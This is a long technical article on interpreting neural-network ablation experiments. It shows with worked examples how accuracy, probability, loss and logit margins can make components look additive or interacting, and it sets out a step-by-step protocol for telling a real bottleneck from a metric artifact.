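The log-odds of a legal move also depend on how many moves are legal. Suppose a network always gives legal moves a logit of 5.0 and illegal ones 0.0. With 10 legal moves and 50 illegal ones, the log-odds are 3.4 and the network moves legally 97% of the time. With 2 legal moves and 58 illegal ones, the log-odds are 1.6 and it moves legally 84% of the time. The network separates legal from illegal moves equally well in both positions, and subtracting the log-odds of a random guess, ln(10/50) or ln(2/58), gives 5.0 each time. Without this correction, individual items fail at more widely spread points when the test set has a wide range of positions, which makes the averaged accuracy curve look more gradual.

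A network that no longer represents most of the board can still score well on total probability if it identifies one legal move and puts nearly all its probability there. A stricter measure is the lowest logit among the legal moves minus the highest among the illegal ones, which is positive only if the network ranks every legal move above every illegal one. This measure suits a network trained to predict all legal moves. The log-odds are fairer for a network trained on strong players' games, which learns to rate some legal moves very low because strong players rarely make them.

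### Choosing a metric for the question

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing many metrics, since each takes little computation once the network has run, and trusting logit difference most when the results conflict. They consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished explanation, because people often care about whether the network gets the answer right.

For a bottleneck test, one advantage of the margin over a logit difference with a fixed wrong answer is that it turns negative whenever any wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. The researcher can therefore relate each item's curve directly to the model's success or failure on that item. If the researcher also saves the logits of the main wrong answers, they can check whether the strongest wrong answer changes.

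| Question | Metric | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task depend on a bottleneck? | Margin of each item, in logits | Has the strongest wrong answer changed? |
| Does a component favour one particular answer over another? | Logit difference | Did the right answer's log-probability move in the same direction? |
| Does the bottleneck affect answers of several tokens? | Margin of each token, with the correct prefix | Does free generation fail at the same removal? |
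| Can the network still tell legal moves from illegal ones? | Log-odds of a legal move, corrected for the number of moves | Has it lost individual legal moves? |
| Has the ablation damaged the network in general? | KL divergence on unrelated text | Is the change spread over many tokens or confined to a few? |
| What would a user notice? | Accuracy on answers that the network writes itself | How many answers changed in each direction? |

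## Does the evidence for separate heuristics depend on the scale of measurement?

Some of the evidence for separate heuristics depends on the scale of measurement. If a network performs a task using many separate heuristics, ablating several of them together should do as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. But for the same components, the damage can add up this way in logits and not in probability or accuracy. The case for heuristics in arithmetic and Othello rests mostly on evidence about what individual neurons respond to, which depends much less on the scale. The case that residual networks behave like ensembles relies more on the shape of an error curve.

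### Two components on four scales

Suppose a network chooses between two tokens with a margin of 4.0. Components A and B each contribute 2.5 to the margin, and the rest of the network subtracts 1.0.

| Ablated | Margin | Probability | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Either A or B | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Both | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0 |
| **Separate damage, added up** | **5.0** | **0.33** | **0.37** | **0** |
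| **Joint damage** | **5.0** | **0.71** | **1.30** | **1** |

In logits, the effects of removing A and B add exactly. In probability, removing both does more than twice the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In accuracy, neither component seems to matter until both are removed, which looks like an OR arrangement, where either component is enough.

If the rest of the network instead subtracts 4.0, the intact margin is only 1.0. Removing either component lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.18, and removing both lowers it to 0.02. The separate losses add up to 1.10, while the joint loss is 0.71. Accuracy drops to zero at the first removal and stays there, as it would in an AND arrangement, where the task needs both components. A and B still contribute 2.5 logits each, so a metric can make independent components look redundant or mutually dependent, depending on the starting margin.

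Damage can also be additive in probability but not in logits. If removing either component alone lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.74, and removing both lowers it to 0.50, then each removal alone lowers the logit by 2.8, but removing both lowers it by only 3.9.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

In psychology, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an imaginary experiment in which people recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The chance of correct recall falls further in one condition, but this does not necessarily mean that forgetting is faster there, because recall is only an indirect measure of the information in memory. Loftus drew four curves that could link the two. The difference in forgetting remained with two of the curves, vanished with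 the third, and reversed with the fourth.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a formula in which the chance of recall is 1 − exp(−(information/50)⁶). If one group starts with 70 units of information, another starts with 55, and both lose 15, recall falls from almost 100% to 83% in the first group and from 83% to 23% in the second. This interaction disappears when the experimenter converts recall back into information, because both groups lost the same amount.

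Loftus called an interaction uninterpretable if rescaling the scores without changing their order could remove it. With two components, this is possible whenever removing each one lowers the score whether or not the other is in place. In the example of A and B, replacing the four probabilities with 2, 1, 1 and 0 keeps their order and makes the damage additive. If the two separate removals gave different scores, replacing the four probabilities with 3, 2, 1 and 0 would do the same.

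An interaction that crosses over survives every order-preserving change of scale. In the memory experiment, one condition might give better recall than the other after 5 seconds but worse recall after 20. In a network, the margin might be 4.0 intact, 3.0 without A, 1.0 without B and 2.0 without both. Removing A then lowers the margin when B is intact but raises it when B is gone, perhaps because A malfunctions without B's signal. Rescaling that preserves the order of these margins can't give A the same effect in both cases.

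Accuracy scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 fall between these two types. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such an interaction "borderline nonremovable", because it counts as real only if the first removal has exactly no effect. They warn against drawing that conclusion from scores at the ceiling or floor, where small effects are hard to detect. Accuracy on a single item is an extreme case, since margins of 4.0 and 1.5 both score 1.

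Crossing interactions seem rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of one psychology journal and classified only four as nonremovable. They also gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and staff, and only four correctly identified a removable interaction.

An interaction can be real even if a change of scale would remove it. For example, when a backup head replaces part of another head's contribution, the dependency between them is real, but a change of scale may well remove the interaction from the scores. Researchers therefore need an independent reason to trust a scale. For transformers, the best reason is that the residual stream adds up component outputs before the network computes its logits.

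With more than two levels of damage, data can rule out additivity on every scale without a crossing. Loftus explains this test, called double cancellation, with a set of nine numbers. Here they are as accuracies for two components that a researcher can leave intact, turn down to half strength or remove:

| | A removed | A at half strength | A intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B intact** | 50% | 70% | 90% |
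| **B at half strength** | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| **B removed** | 10% | 35% | 55% |

If an order-preserving scale made each score the sum of a contribution from A and a contribution from B, intact B plus half-strength A would exceed half-strength B plus intact A, because 70% is above 65%. Similarly, half-strength B with A removed would exceed half-strength A with B removed, because 45% is above 35%. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the half-strength terms implies that intact B alone would score higher than intact A alone. But the table has 50% for B alone and 55% for A alone, so no order-preserving scale makes these components additive.

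### The same problem in genetics

In genetics, epistasis means that the effect of a mutation depends on which other mutations are present. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* distinguishes two origins of this dependence. One of them, "global" epistasis, comes from a simple nonlinearity between the genes and the organism's fitness. The mutations may contribute additively to some hidden quantity, and the nonlinearity makes them seem to interact.

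*Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* gives the example of fitness equal to exp(λ), where λ is the hidden sum. If two mutations each add 1 to λ, each multiplies fitness by about 2.7, but the second adds about 2.7 times as much fitness as the first. Softmax has a similar effect on logits.

Researchers can partly measure how much apparent interaction is due to scale. In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) estimated the scale for seven published datasets with reported interactions among several mutations. Five had a nonlinear scale. After correcting for it, they still found significant interactions in all seven, so a nonlinear scale and real interactions can occur together.

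*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* argues, more sceptically, that a global transformation can always absorb specific interactions, and that specific interactions can always represent a global transformation. The first claim is true only if the transformation can reverse the order of some scores, because no order-preserving transformation can remove Loftus's crossing interactions. For all other interactions the argument holds, and the data alone may not determine which description is better.

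### Smooth error in residual networks

Veit and colleagues inferred that their 54-block image classifier behaves like an ensemble because its error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks at random. They measured the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

The numbers do not show that the blocks are additive on this scale. Removing one block usually had no noticeable effect, and removing ten raised the error from about 6% to about 20%. After twenty, Veit and colleagues report "a severe drop in performance". Later removals did more damage than earlier ones. The threshold effect could explain this, and so could dependence between the blocks. Plotting each image's margin for each order of deletion would help distinguish these explanations.

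Changing the horizontal axis also changes the shape of the curve. Veit and colleagues treat the network as an ensemble of paths. Only a thousandth of those paths remain at the tenth deletion, when the error is still far below the 90% expected from guessing. If they had plotted error against the share of paths remaining, more than four fifths of the rise would have occurred over the last thousandth of the axis, and the smooth curve would have looked abrupt.

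Veit and colleagues attribute this to path length. Almost all of the training signal came from paths through only 5 to 17 blocks, and shorter paths are more likely to survive deletions. By their formula, ten deletions leave 34% of the paths through 5 blocks and 1.5% of those through 17, while twenty leave 9% and 0.005%. That fits a mild decline followed by a severe one, but whether performance changes smoothly with the number of ensemble members then depends on which paths count as members.

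The single-block deletions are stronger evidence against a bottleneck. If one block did an indispensable step for every image, deleting it would reduce accuracy to chance, and the loss would be visible even with a pass-or-fail metric. Deleting the blocks that reduce the image's resolution had the largest effects, but even those were modest. This rules out a bottleneck in any single block, though not one in a pair of blocks that can replace each other.

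Two other results support the ensemble view without relying on an ablation curve. Veit and colleagues trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, and its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports an error of 6.42% for a network with 14 layers and many parallel branches, close to the 6.37% and 6.61% of two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. These results show that collections of short paths can do the task, but they are less informative about how an ordinarily trained deep network does it, because both networks were trained differently.

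### Arithmetic heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues chose arithmetic problems whose answers are single tokens, which for Llama3-8B meant results between 0 and 1,000. Using single-token answers rules out any steepening from answer length but does not remove the threshold effect.

They located the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, separately for each of the four operations, and sorted them by type of heuristic. In their first ablation, they zeroed all the neurons of one type and measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the type and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the matching problems fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it usually fell less on the others.

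Nikankin and colleagues say that most answers survive ablation because other heuristics also support them, and because heuristic neurons don't always respond to the problems they should. But accuracy doesn't show how much the ablation reduced the margins. If the margins followed a normal distribution, a fall from 95% to 66% would mean that the average margin had shrunk by three quarters. If many problems had margins below 0.3 logits, however, a loss of 0.3 logits could produce the same fall. A three-quarters reduction would be hard to reconcile with their claim that each heuristic boosts the answer only slightly.

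The contrast between matching and non-matching problems is also a removable interaction. If the matching problems had smaller margins before ablation, the same loss in logits would flip more of their answers.

The second ablation avoids this difficulty. For each arithmetic problem, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed neurons from the heuristics that should apply to it, and compared the result with zeroing the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't. Both ablations start from the same margin, so the one that leaves the lower score on a given problem did more damage, and an order-preserving change of scale cannot reverse that ranking. Zeroing the relevant neurons did much more damage. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

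This result shows that the chosen neurons matter for the problems they match, but not that their effects are additive. To test additivity, a researcher could ablate two heuristics separately and then together, and compare the sum of the separate losses of margin with the joint loss. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which arithmetic performance fell sharply when all the heuristic neurons were zeroed at once, while many other abilities were comparatively unaffected. This doesn't establish additivity either, because arithmetic would fail this way whether the network had lost every member of an ensemble or a single bottleneck.

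Nikankin and colleagues also used a continuous metric, but it has its own threshold. To test whether their selected components were sufficient, they ablated everything else and divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token. If the correct answer's logit is 20.0, this ratio is 1 whether the runner-up's is 10.0 or 19.9. It falls below 1 only when a wrong answer has the highest logit. They report that the selected components account for 96% of the model's performance, but the correct answer's margin over the runner-up could still have shrunk considerably.

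In another check, they replaced single components and measured the effects in logits instead of probabilities, and the most influential components stayed the same. This supports their choice of components but provides little evidence about additivity, because a change of scale can preserve the ranking of separate effects and still change how those effects combine.

The evidence that doesn't depend on a performance metric comes from the neurons' responses. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the top neurons to at least one heuristic type. A neuron qualified if its most activating problems overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the heuristic covers. For a heuristic that covers half of all problems, such as an even first operand, random activations would give an overlap of about 50%, so this test is stricter for narrow heuristics than for broad ones.

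They also added up what the heuristic neurons contributed to the logit of the correct answer in 50 problems the model solved and 50 it got wrong. The total was slightly higher for the solved problems, although the failed ones had more matching neurons on average. This is a more direct test of whether small contributions add up to an answer, and the result modestly supports that idea.

### Pattern neurons in Othello

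*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, examines an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. A move is legal if it is next to a straight line of the opponent's pieces that ends in one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns, and for any given square, between 15 and 18 of them can make a move there legal.

The post's main evidence is again what neurons respond to. The researchers treated each neuron as a detector and scored it by F1, which is high only if the neuron is active for nearly all the positions it should detect and few others. 610 neurons had an F1 above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75% of the patterns. The post's conclusion doesn't depend on the shape of a cumulative ablation curve, because the post doesn't contain one.

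The researchers ablated the pattern neurons to check that they affect the output. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the relevant square by an average of 1.5% and raised that of other squares by 0.03%. If these are percentage points, the second figure is weak evidence that the effect is specific. Probabilities must sum to one, so a loss of 1.5 points spread over the roughly 60 other possible outputs raises each by 0.025 points on average, regardless of the neuron's function.

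The first figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of legal moves. The network learned from random games, so it spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves. With two legal moves, a drop of 1.5 percentage points from 50% to 48.5% is a change of 0.06 in log-odds. With twenty, the same drop from 5% to 3.5% is a change of 0.37, six times as large.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, scored the same ablations with several metrics. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it a legal move and zeroed the neurons that respond to the first. They then compared positions where only the first pattern was present with positions where only the second was. These are the results for the 48 squares away from the centre:

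| Metric | First pattern | Second pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit | 1.854 | 0.682 | 2.7 |
| Drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Drop in legal-move accuracy | 0.0016 | 0.00065 | 2.5 |
| Share of cases below 10% of original probability | 0.344 | 0.079 | 4.4 |
| Share below 5% | 0.239 | 0.040 | 6.0 |
| Share below 1% | 0.077 | 0.0076 | 10 |

The paper's summary reports damage about 5 to 10 times stronger for the targeted pattern, but only the stricter cutoffs give ratios that high. Cutoffs tend to exaggerate such differences. Suppose the drops in logit followed two normal distributions with the averages in the table and a spread of 1.8. A cutoff at 2.3 logits, roughly 10% of the original probability, would give a ratio of 2.2, and one at 4.6 logits, roughly 1%, would give 4.3. The neurons matter more for their own pattern under every metric, but how much more depends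 on the metric.

Legal-move accuracy barely changed, staying at about 99.8%. Singh and colleagues explain that the metric counts a position as wrong only if an illegal move ranks among the top K, where K is the number of legal moves. A legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above every illegal one. An ablation curve based on this metric could have a long plateau while the network lost one rule after another.

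They also tested the rules by replacing neurons with short decision trees that compute each neuron's activation from the state of the board, and the network kept predicting legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons or fixing them at their average activation caused a sharp drop in accuracy. The substitution shows that simple rules can stand in for these neurons, and it doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the drop.

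Even so, many neurons with narrow roles could together carry out one general procedure. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a short program that checks every square in turn would look like many unrelated local checks if they all ran in parallel. The post doesn't rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

### Heuristics alongside a world model

The usual alternative to heuristics in these networks is a world model, an internal representation of the situation that the network uses to make predictions. A network can have both, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the example of an Othello network that represents the board but also relies on brittle heuristics.

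Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a similar combination in a transformer trained on Sudoku solutions. From its middle layers, they could read off which digits each row, column and box already contained, a representation that many predictions share. In the last feedforward block, they found neurons that each detect when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. These neurons resemble a collection of narrow rules.

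To check that the network uses the shared representation, Kniazev and Fijalkow altered that representation so that a digit seemed to be already present in the target cell's row, column and box. The logit of the correct move averaged 16.8 beforehand and fell by up to about 25, and the network's top choice changed in 99% of cases. A much smaller fall might have changed nearly as many choices, so the logits add information to the pass-or-fail figure. But they changed the row, column and box together, so the test doesn't show whether the three effects are additive.

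The choice of behaviour to score can matter more than the scale. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), ablating a navigation mechanism called the compass left the network's moves legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations. A researcher who counted only legal moves would have seen a plateau and might have concluded that the compass was unimportant.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) tests whether a transformer plans a path to its goal in a simple grid world. The researchers blocked the network's access to its memories of places between its position and the goal, and measured the effect on loss. Loss did not change, so they concluded that the network doesn't plan in this way. But they included only cases in which the network reached the goal, where it may have been confident of the right action. A fall in margin from 6.0 to 4.0 adds less than 0.02 to the loss, so the lack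 of a visible change in loss would be more convincing if the margin hadn't changed either.

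## How can one test whether a cliff lies in the network or in the metric?

A researcher can check whether the margin drops as suddenly as accuracy in the same ablated runs. If the margin falls steadily and accuracy drops where the margin crosses zero, the cliff comes from the metric. If the margin also drops suddenly, the cause lies in the network or the ablation, and further checks can help distinguish a bottleneck from backup components or artificial damage.

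Two hypothetical networks illustrate what each step of the test contributes. Each has 16 removable components that together add 8.0 to the margin, while the rest of the network subtracts 2.0. In network one, every component adds 0.5. In network two, a single bottleneck adds all 8.0, and the researcher happens to remove it twelfth. Margins vary little across test items, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The losses are for an average item with two possible answers.

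| Removed | Margin, one | Margin, two | Loss, one | Loss, two | Accuracy, one | Accuracy, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.47 | 0.002 | 98% | 100% |
| 12 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 50% | 0% |
| 13 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.97 | 2.13 | 2% | 0% |
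| 16 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0% | 0% |

Both accuracy curves have a cliff at about the twelfth removal. Loss distinguishes the two networks because it is already rising in network one by the eighth removal, but the elbow in the loss curve could still mislead someone who saw only that curve. The margin distinguishes the networks most clearly.

### 1. Write down the predictions

A researcher who has already seen the curve can usually find a story that fits it, so the predictions should come first. These are the predictions for the margin:

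| Experiment | Network one | Network two | Does accuracy alone tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one component from the intact network | Falls by 0.5, whichever it is | Falls by 8.0 for the bottleneck and 0 for any other | Yes |
| Remove components one by one | Straight line | One drop of 8.0 | Barely |
| Move the twelfth component to first place | Same straight line | Drop moves to the first removal | Yes |
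| Turn all 16 down together | Straight line from 6.0 to −2.0 | Same straight line | No |

Writing the table also shows which experiments can't decide the question. For example, turning all the components down together gives the same margins in both networks, so no metric could distinguish the two networks.

### 2. Save the logits of every ablated run

If accuracy and margin are measured on different texts or after different ablations, a contrast between them may have nothing to do with the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend one large table with a row per experiment and a column per metric. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* has suitable data, because the logit difference was recorded for each prompt at every step from no ablated heads to half of them.

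With 1,000 items, 20 removal orders and 17 points per curve, a test produces 340,000 outputs. Saving all the logits takes 34 gigabytes, at two bytes per logit and 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Accuracy, margin and loss need only the logits of the correct answer and the strongest few wrong ones, plus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. If the researcher saves only these values, they have to calculate KL divergence during the run.

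The saved logits should reproduce the intact network's known accuracy. If they don't, the researcher may have saved the logit for the wrong token, such as "Rome" without the space that normally precedes it.

### 3. Plot the margin of every item

Plotting a separate line for each item can reveal a collapse that an average would hide. In network one, the lines fall in parallel and nearly all cross zero between removals 11 and 13. In network two, every line drops by 8.0 at removal 12. If the lines dropped at different removals, that would suggest that different items depend on different components. If a line only becomes steeper, a different wrong answer may have become the highest-scoring wrong answer.

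### 4. Predict the curve from single removals

The researcher next removes each component alone from the intact network and records how much margin each item loses. If the components are additive in logits, an item's margin after n removals is

intact margin − sum of the n separate losses.

The predicted accuracy is the share of items for which this number is above zero. It serves as a null model because it gives the accuracy curve the network would have if its components did not interact.

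For network one, the model predicts 98%, 50% and 2% after 11, 12 and 13 removals, as observed. But it also predicts network two's curve correctly, because removing the bottleneck alone causes a loss of 8.0. A match therefore shows only that the separate losses explain the cliff. To tell whether the metric made it, the researcher also has to look at the sizes of those losses. The largest is 0.5 in network one and 8.0 in network two.

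A mismatch between the predicted and real losses points to an interaction. If a task needs all of three components, removing any one of them causes a loss of 8.0, so the model predicts a loss of 24.0 for removing all three, but the real loss is 8.0. If either of two components is enough, the model predicts no loss from removing both, but the real loss is 8.0. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. Removing three main heads together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

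*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in four models. The damage from ablating five heads, plus the damage from separately ablating the rest of their group, was greater than the damage from ablating the whole group at once. However, damage was measured as the share that was lost of the models' gain from seeing the same tokens twice. This share can't rise far above 100%, so some of the apparent overlap may come from the metric.

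In a network with thousands of components, the effects of removing components one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing many together. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested additive predictions of the margin in image classifiers, including a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, small components that each respond to a visual pattern. When they zeroed random sets of 5% of the ResNet's filters, the sum of the filters' separate effects correlated at 0.34 with the actual margins. Fitting a score for each filter by linear regression on 100,000 random joint ablations raised the correlation to 0.65. A fitted score reflects what a filter contributes when others are also missing, as they are along an ablation curve.

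The fitted scores become less reliable further from the conditions used to fit them. In a smaller classifier, Shah and colleagues fitted the scores with 10% of the filters ablated. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. A cliff at 50% would be far outside this range. Correlation also ignores the overall level, so predictions that were all 2.0 logits too high could correlate perfectly with the actual margins and still put network one's cliff four removals too late. The researcher should therefore compare the predicted and actual margins directly.

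In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) proposes fitting an additive model to some joint interventions and testing it on others. The researcher adds terms for pairs of components only if the remaining error is larger than the noise and the pairs reduce it reproducibly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive model explained 98.3% of the variance in how joint interventions changed the model's refusal of requests, and adding pairs brought no detectable improvement. In GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John, pairs did improve the predictions. The most useful of the three pairings was between heads that promote the right name and heads that work against it. Whether a network looks additive therefore depends on the task.

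### 5. Vary the length of the answers

Longer answers should move a cliff that comes from the metric, because an exact match then needs more tokens to survive. Suppose that every token has the margins in the first table, independently of the others. Exact match falls to 50% after this many removals:

| Tokens in the answer | Network one, greedy decoding | Network one, sampling | Network two, either method |
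|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 12 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.3 | 12 |

Sampling separates the networks well, but greedy decoding barely does, because a shift of less than one removal is hard to see. A researcher can calculate results for both from logits saved with the correct prefix.

This comparison fails if the longer answers are also harder per token, so the intact network's margins per token should be about the same at every length. If they aren't, the researcher can choose items whose margins match.

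### 6. Check the size of the test set

A score of zero on n test items is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy of up to about 3/n. This is three times the resolution of 1/n that Schaeffer and colleagues describe for an accuracy score. If the true accuracy is a, the chance of no right answers is (1 − a)ⁿ, which is 5% when a is about 3/n. Zero out of 100 is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3%, and zero out of 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

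The same holds for failures near the top of the curve. After 11 removals, 2.3% of items fail in network one. A test with 20 items has a 63% chance of showing none of these failures, compared with 10% for a test with 100 items. Too small a test set can therefore hide the gradual decline at either end of a cliff and make it look more abrupt.

Adding test items makes the accuracy curve more precise but doesn't show how the margin changes. Network one's accuracy passes through 50% and network two's doesn't, but if the items were even more alike, network one could also fall from 100% to 0% in a single step. A set of 1,000 versions of one sentence about the same ten landmarks is not 1,000 independent items. If leaving out one landmark noticeably changes the curve, the test set has fewer independent items than its size suggests.

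### 7. Repeat with other removal orders

Changing the order in which components are removed shows whether the cliff follows a particular component. Removing the twelfth component first is the most informative change. Network one's margin then falls to 5.5 and its cliff stays where it was, while network two fails immediately. In random orders, the bottleneck's position has a standard deviation of 4.6 removals, so researchers should plot each order separately.

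If the components contribute unequally, an additive network's cliff moves too, but it always occurs where the removed contributions add up to 6.0. Plotting each curve against the predicted loss of margin instead of the number of removals should therefore line up the cliffs. If they stay scattered, that suggests the components interact.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) comes close to this design. It ablated seven shares of the attention heads, from 1% to 20%, under several rankings and in random order, and plotted the results as separate lines. It measured both loss on ordinary text and task scores. The last two shares are 15% and 20%, however, so a jump between them could have happened anywhere in that gap. Some of the models also run the same layers several times. For these, the share counts each use of a head separately, so a given percentage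 isn't the same dose in every model.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a protocol for testing whether a set of components produces a behaviour. It includes a baseline of random components and measurements of unrelated behaviours. These checks alone don't determine whether a cliff lies in the network or in the metric, because ablating all 16 components would cause the same total damage in both networks.

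A random baseline can fail when the ablated set is large. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B belonged to the group. They formed a majority in 17 layers, which meant that any random set with the same number of heads per layer had to include 222 of them. Ablating this random set destroyed 90.5% of the gain, almost as much as the 97.1% for the group. Ablating a set of equal size drawn only from heads outside the group destroyed 2.9%. In another model, ablating the group raised the loss on natural text by 4.8, so the damage went well beyond the behaviour under study.

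### 8. Turn components down gradually

Removing whole components leaves large gaps between the points on a damage curve. Partial ablation fills these gaps by scaling a component's output down in steps, for example to 75%, 50%, 25% and finally 0% of its normal value.

Suppose the researcher has removed the first 11 components and now gradually turns down the twelfth. The margin falls linearly from 0.5 to 0.0 in network one and from 6.0 to −2.0 in network two, so network two's sudden drop was partly a result of removing the bottleneck all at once. The bottleneck differs from the other components in the size of its effect. If the researcher turns down all 16 components together, the margin in both networks is 8.0 times the remaining strength, minus 2.0, and accuracy collapses in both when a quarter of the strength is left.

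Researchers have published dose-response curves of this kind, mostly for groups of heads. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) scaled selected heads in eight models, from zero to three times their normal output, and measured the effect attributed to them. In four models, switching the heads off weakened the effect by 12% to 23%, and doubling or tripling their output strengthened it by 5% to 11%. A linear response would have strengthened the effect by at least 12% at double output and 24% at triple output, so even these steadily rising curves flatten above normal output. In two other models the effect levelled off at high output, and in both Llama models it fell substantially at triple output. Because the heads in a group changed together, the curves can't show whether one of them is a bottleneck.

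Gong and colleagues turned down the three main heads in GPT-2 small:

| Share of output removed | Margin | Further loss from ablating a backup head |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 0.10 |

The margin barely changes as the main heads weaken, but the network depends more on each backup head. A gentle dose-response curve can therefore hide a change in which components the network relies on.

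The steps should be neither too large nor too small. Erramilli shows that large interventions pick up more of a network's nonlinear response, while dividing by a very small intervention magnifies measurement error. If a partial ablation does more harm than a complete one, it probably produces activations that later layers can't handle, as with the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues scaled.

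### 9. Repeat with a second type of ablation

If a component carries information the task needs, any replacement that deletes that information should hurt performance. If performance collapses under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the cause is probably a missing constant, as with massive activations, rather than a bottleneck.

Optimal ablation, the method of Li and Janson, is a good second choice because it minimizes the damage from the replacement value. But the best constants may change along an ablation curve as more components are removed, so the researcher has to search for them again at each step. Inserting outputs from matched sentences with different names takes less computation. On the sentences about Mary and John, optimal ablation ranked components much as this method did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

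Mean ablation can also remove too little of a component's contribution. If "yes" is the right answer to every test item, a component that adds 0.5 to "yes" on every item also adds 0.5 on average, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing, even in network one. Balancing the correct answers across the test set prevents this.

### 10. Try the procedure on networks with a known mechanism

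A negative result means little if the test would have missed a bottleneck anyway. The researcher therefore needs control networks whose mechanisms are known in advance. The first could calculate one intermediate result that every answer depends on. The second would give the same answers by adding up many independent rules, with the same number of components and a similar starting margin. The test fails if it misses the bottleneck in the first network or finds one in the second.

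*Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles human-readable programs into transformers, so the researcher knows what each part does. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with the weights of the compiled transformers. But most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, unlike those in trained networks, so compiled networks are a poor test of whether zero ablation causes artificial damage.

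In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow known mechanisms. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in both the program and the network, and penalized the network if its output did not change as the program's did. With this penalty alone, components outside the intended mechanism still affected some outputs, so they also penalized any change in the output from swapping activations outside it. The collection has 86 networks, including one that does a simplified version of the task with Mary and John.

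These networks need checking before they can serve as controls for a cliff. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main ones until they passed both swap tests on every validation item. But the tests check only whether the output is right, so a component outside the mechanism could lower a margin from 6.0 to 1.0 and still pass. On five tasks, Gupta and colleagues also compared components by KL divergence, which separated those inside the mechanism from those outside very well. Outside components can still supply constants, though, so resampling is a fairer ablation here than zeroing.

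Several studies have used controls of this kind. Gupta and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits, and Erramilli used Tracr networks to show that the need for interaction terms depends on how the researcher divides a network into components. Gong and colleagues simulated 100 dormant backups and 100 irrelevant components, and scores based on the intact state separated the two groups no better than chance. These experiments test whether a method finds the right components or interactions. A researcher would have to build a matched pair like networks one and two to test the shape of a curve.

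### What the steps can't settle

Backup components can produce a plateau and a drop in the margin under every metric. In GPT-2 small, the three main heads directly contributed 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28. The eight known backups increased their contribution by 1.11, and all the other heads increased theirs by 1.17. The known backups therefore account for about half of the compensation.

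Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore removed the main heads first, then measured every other head again and looked for effects that had grown. They also froze the known backups at their normal outputs so they couldn't respond to the removal, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Both checks depend on a good initial guess of the main heads. When they started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, they identified the known backups no better than chance.

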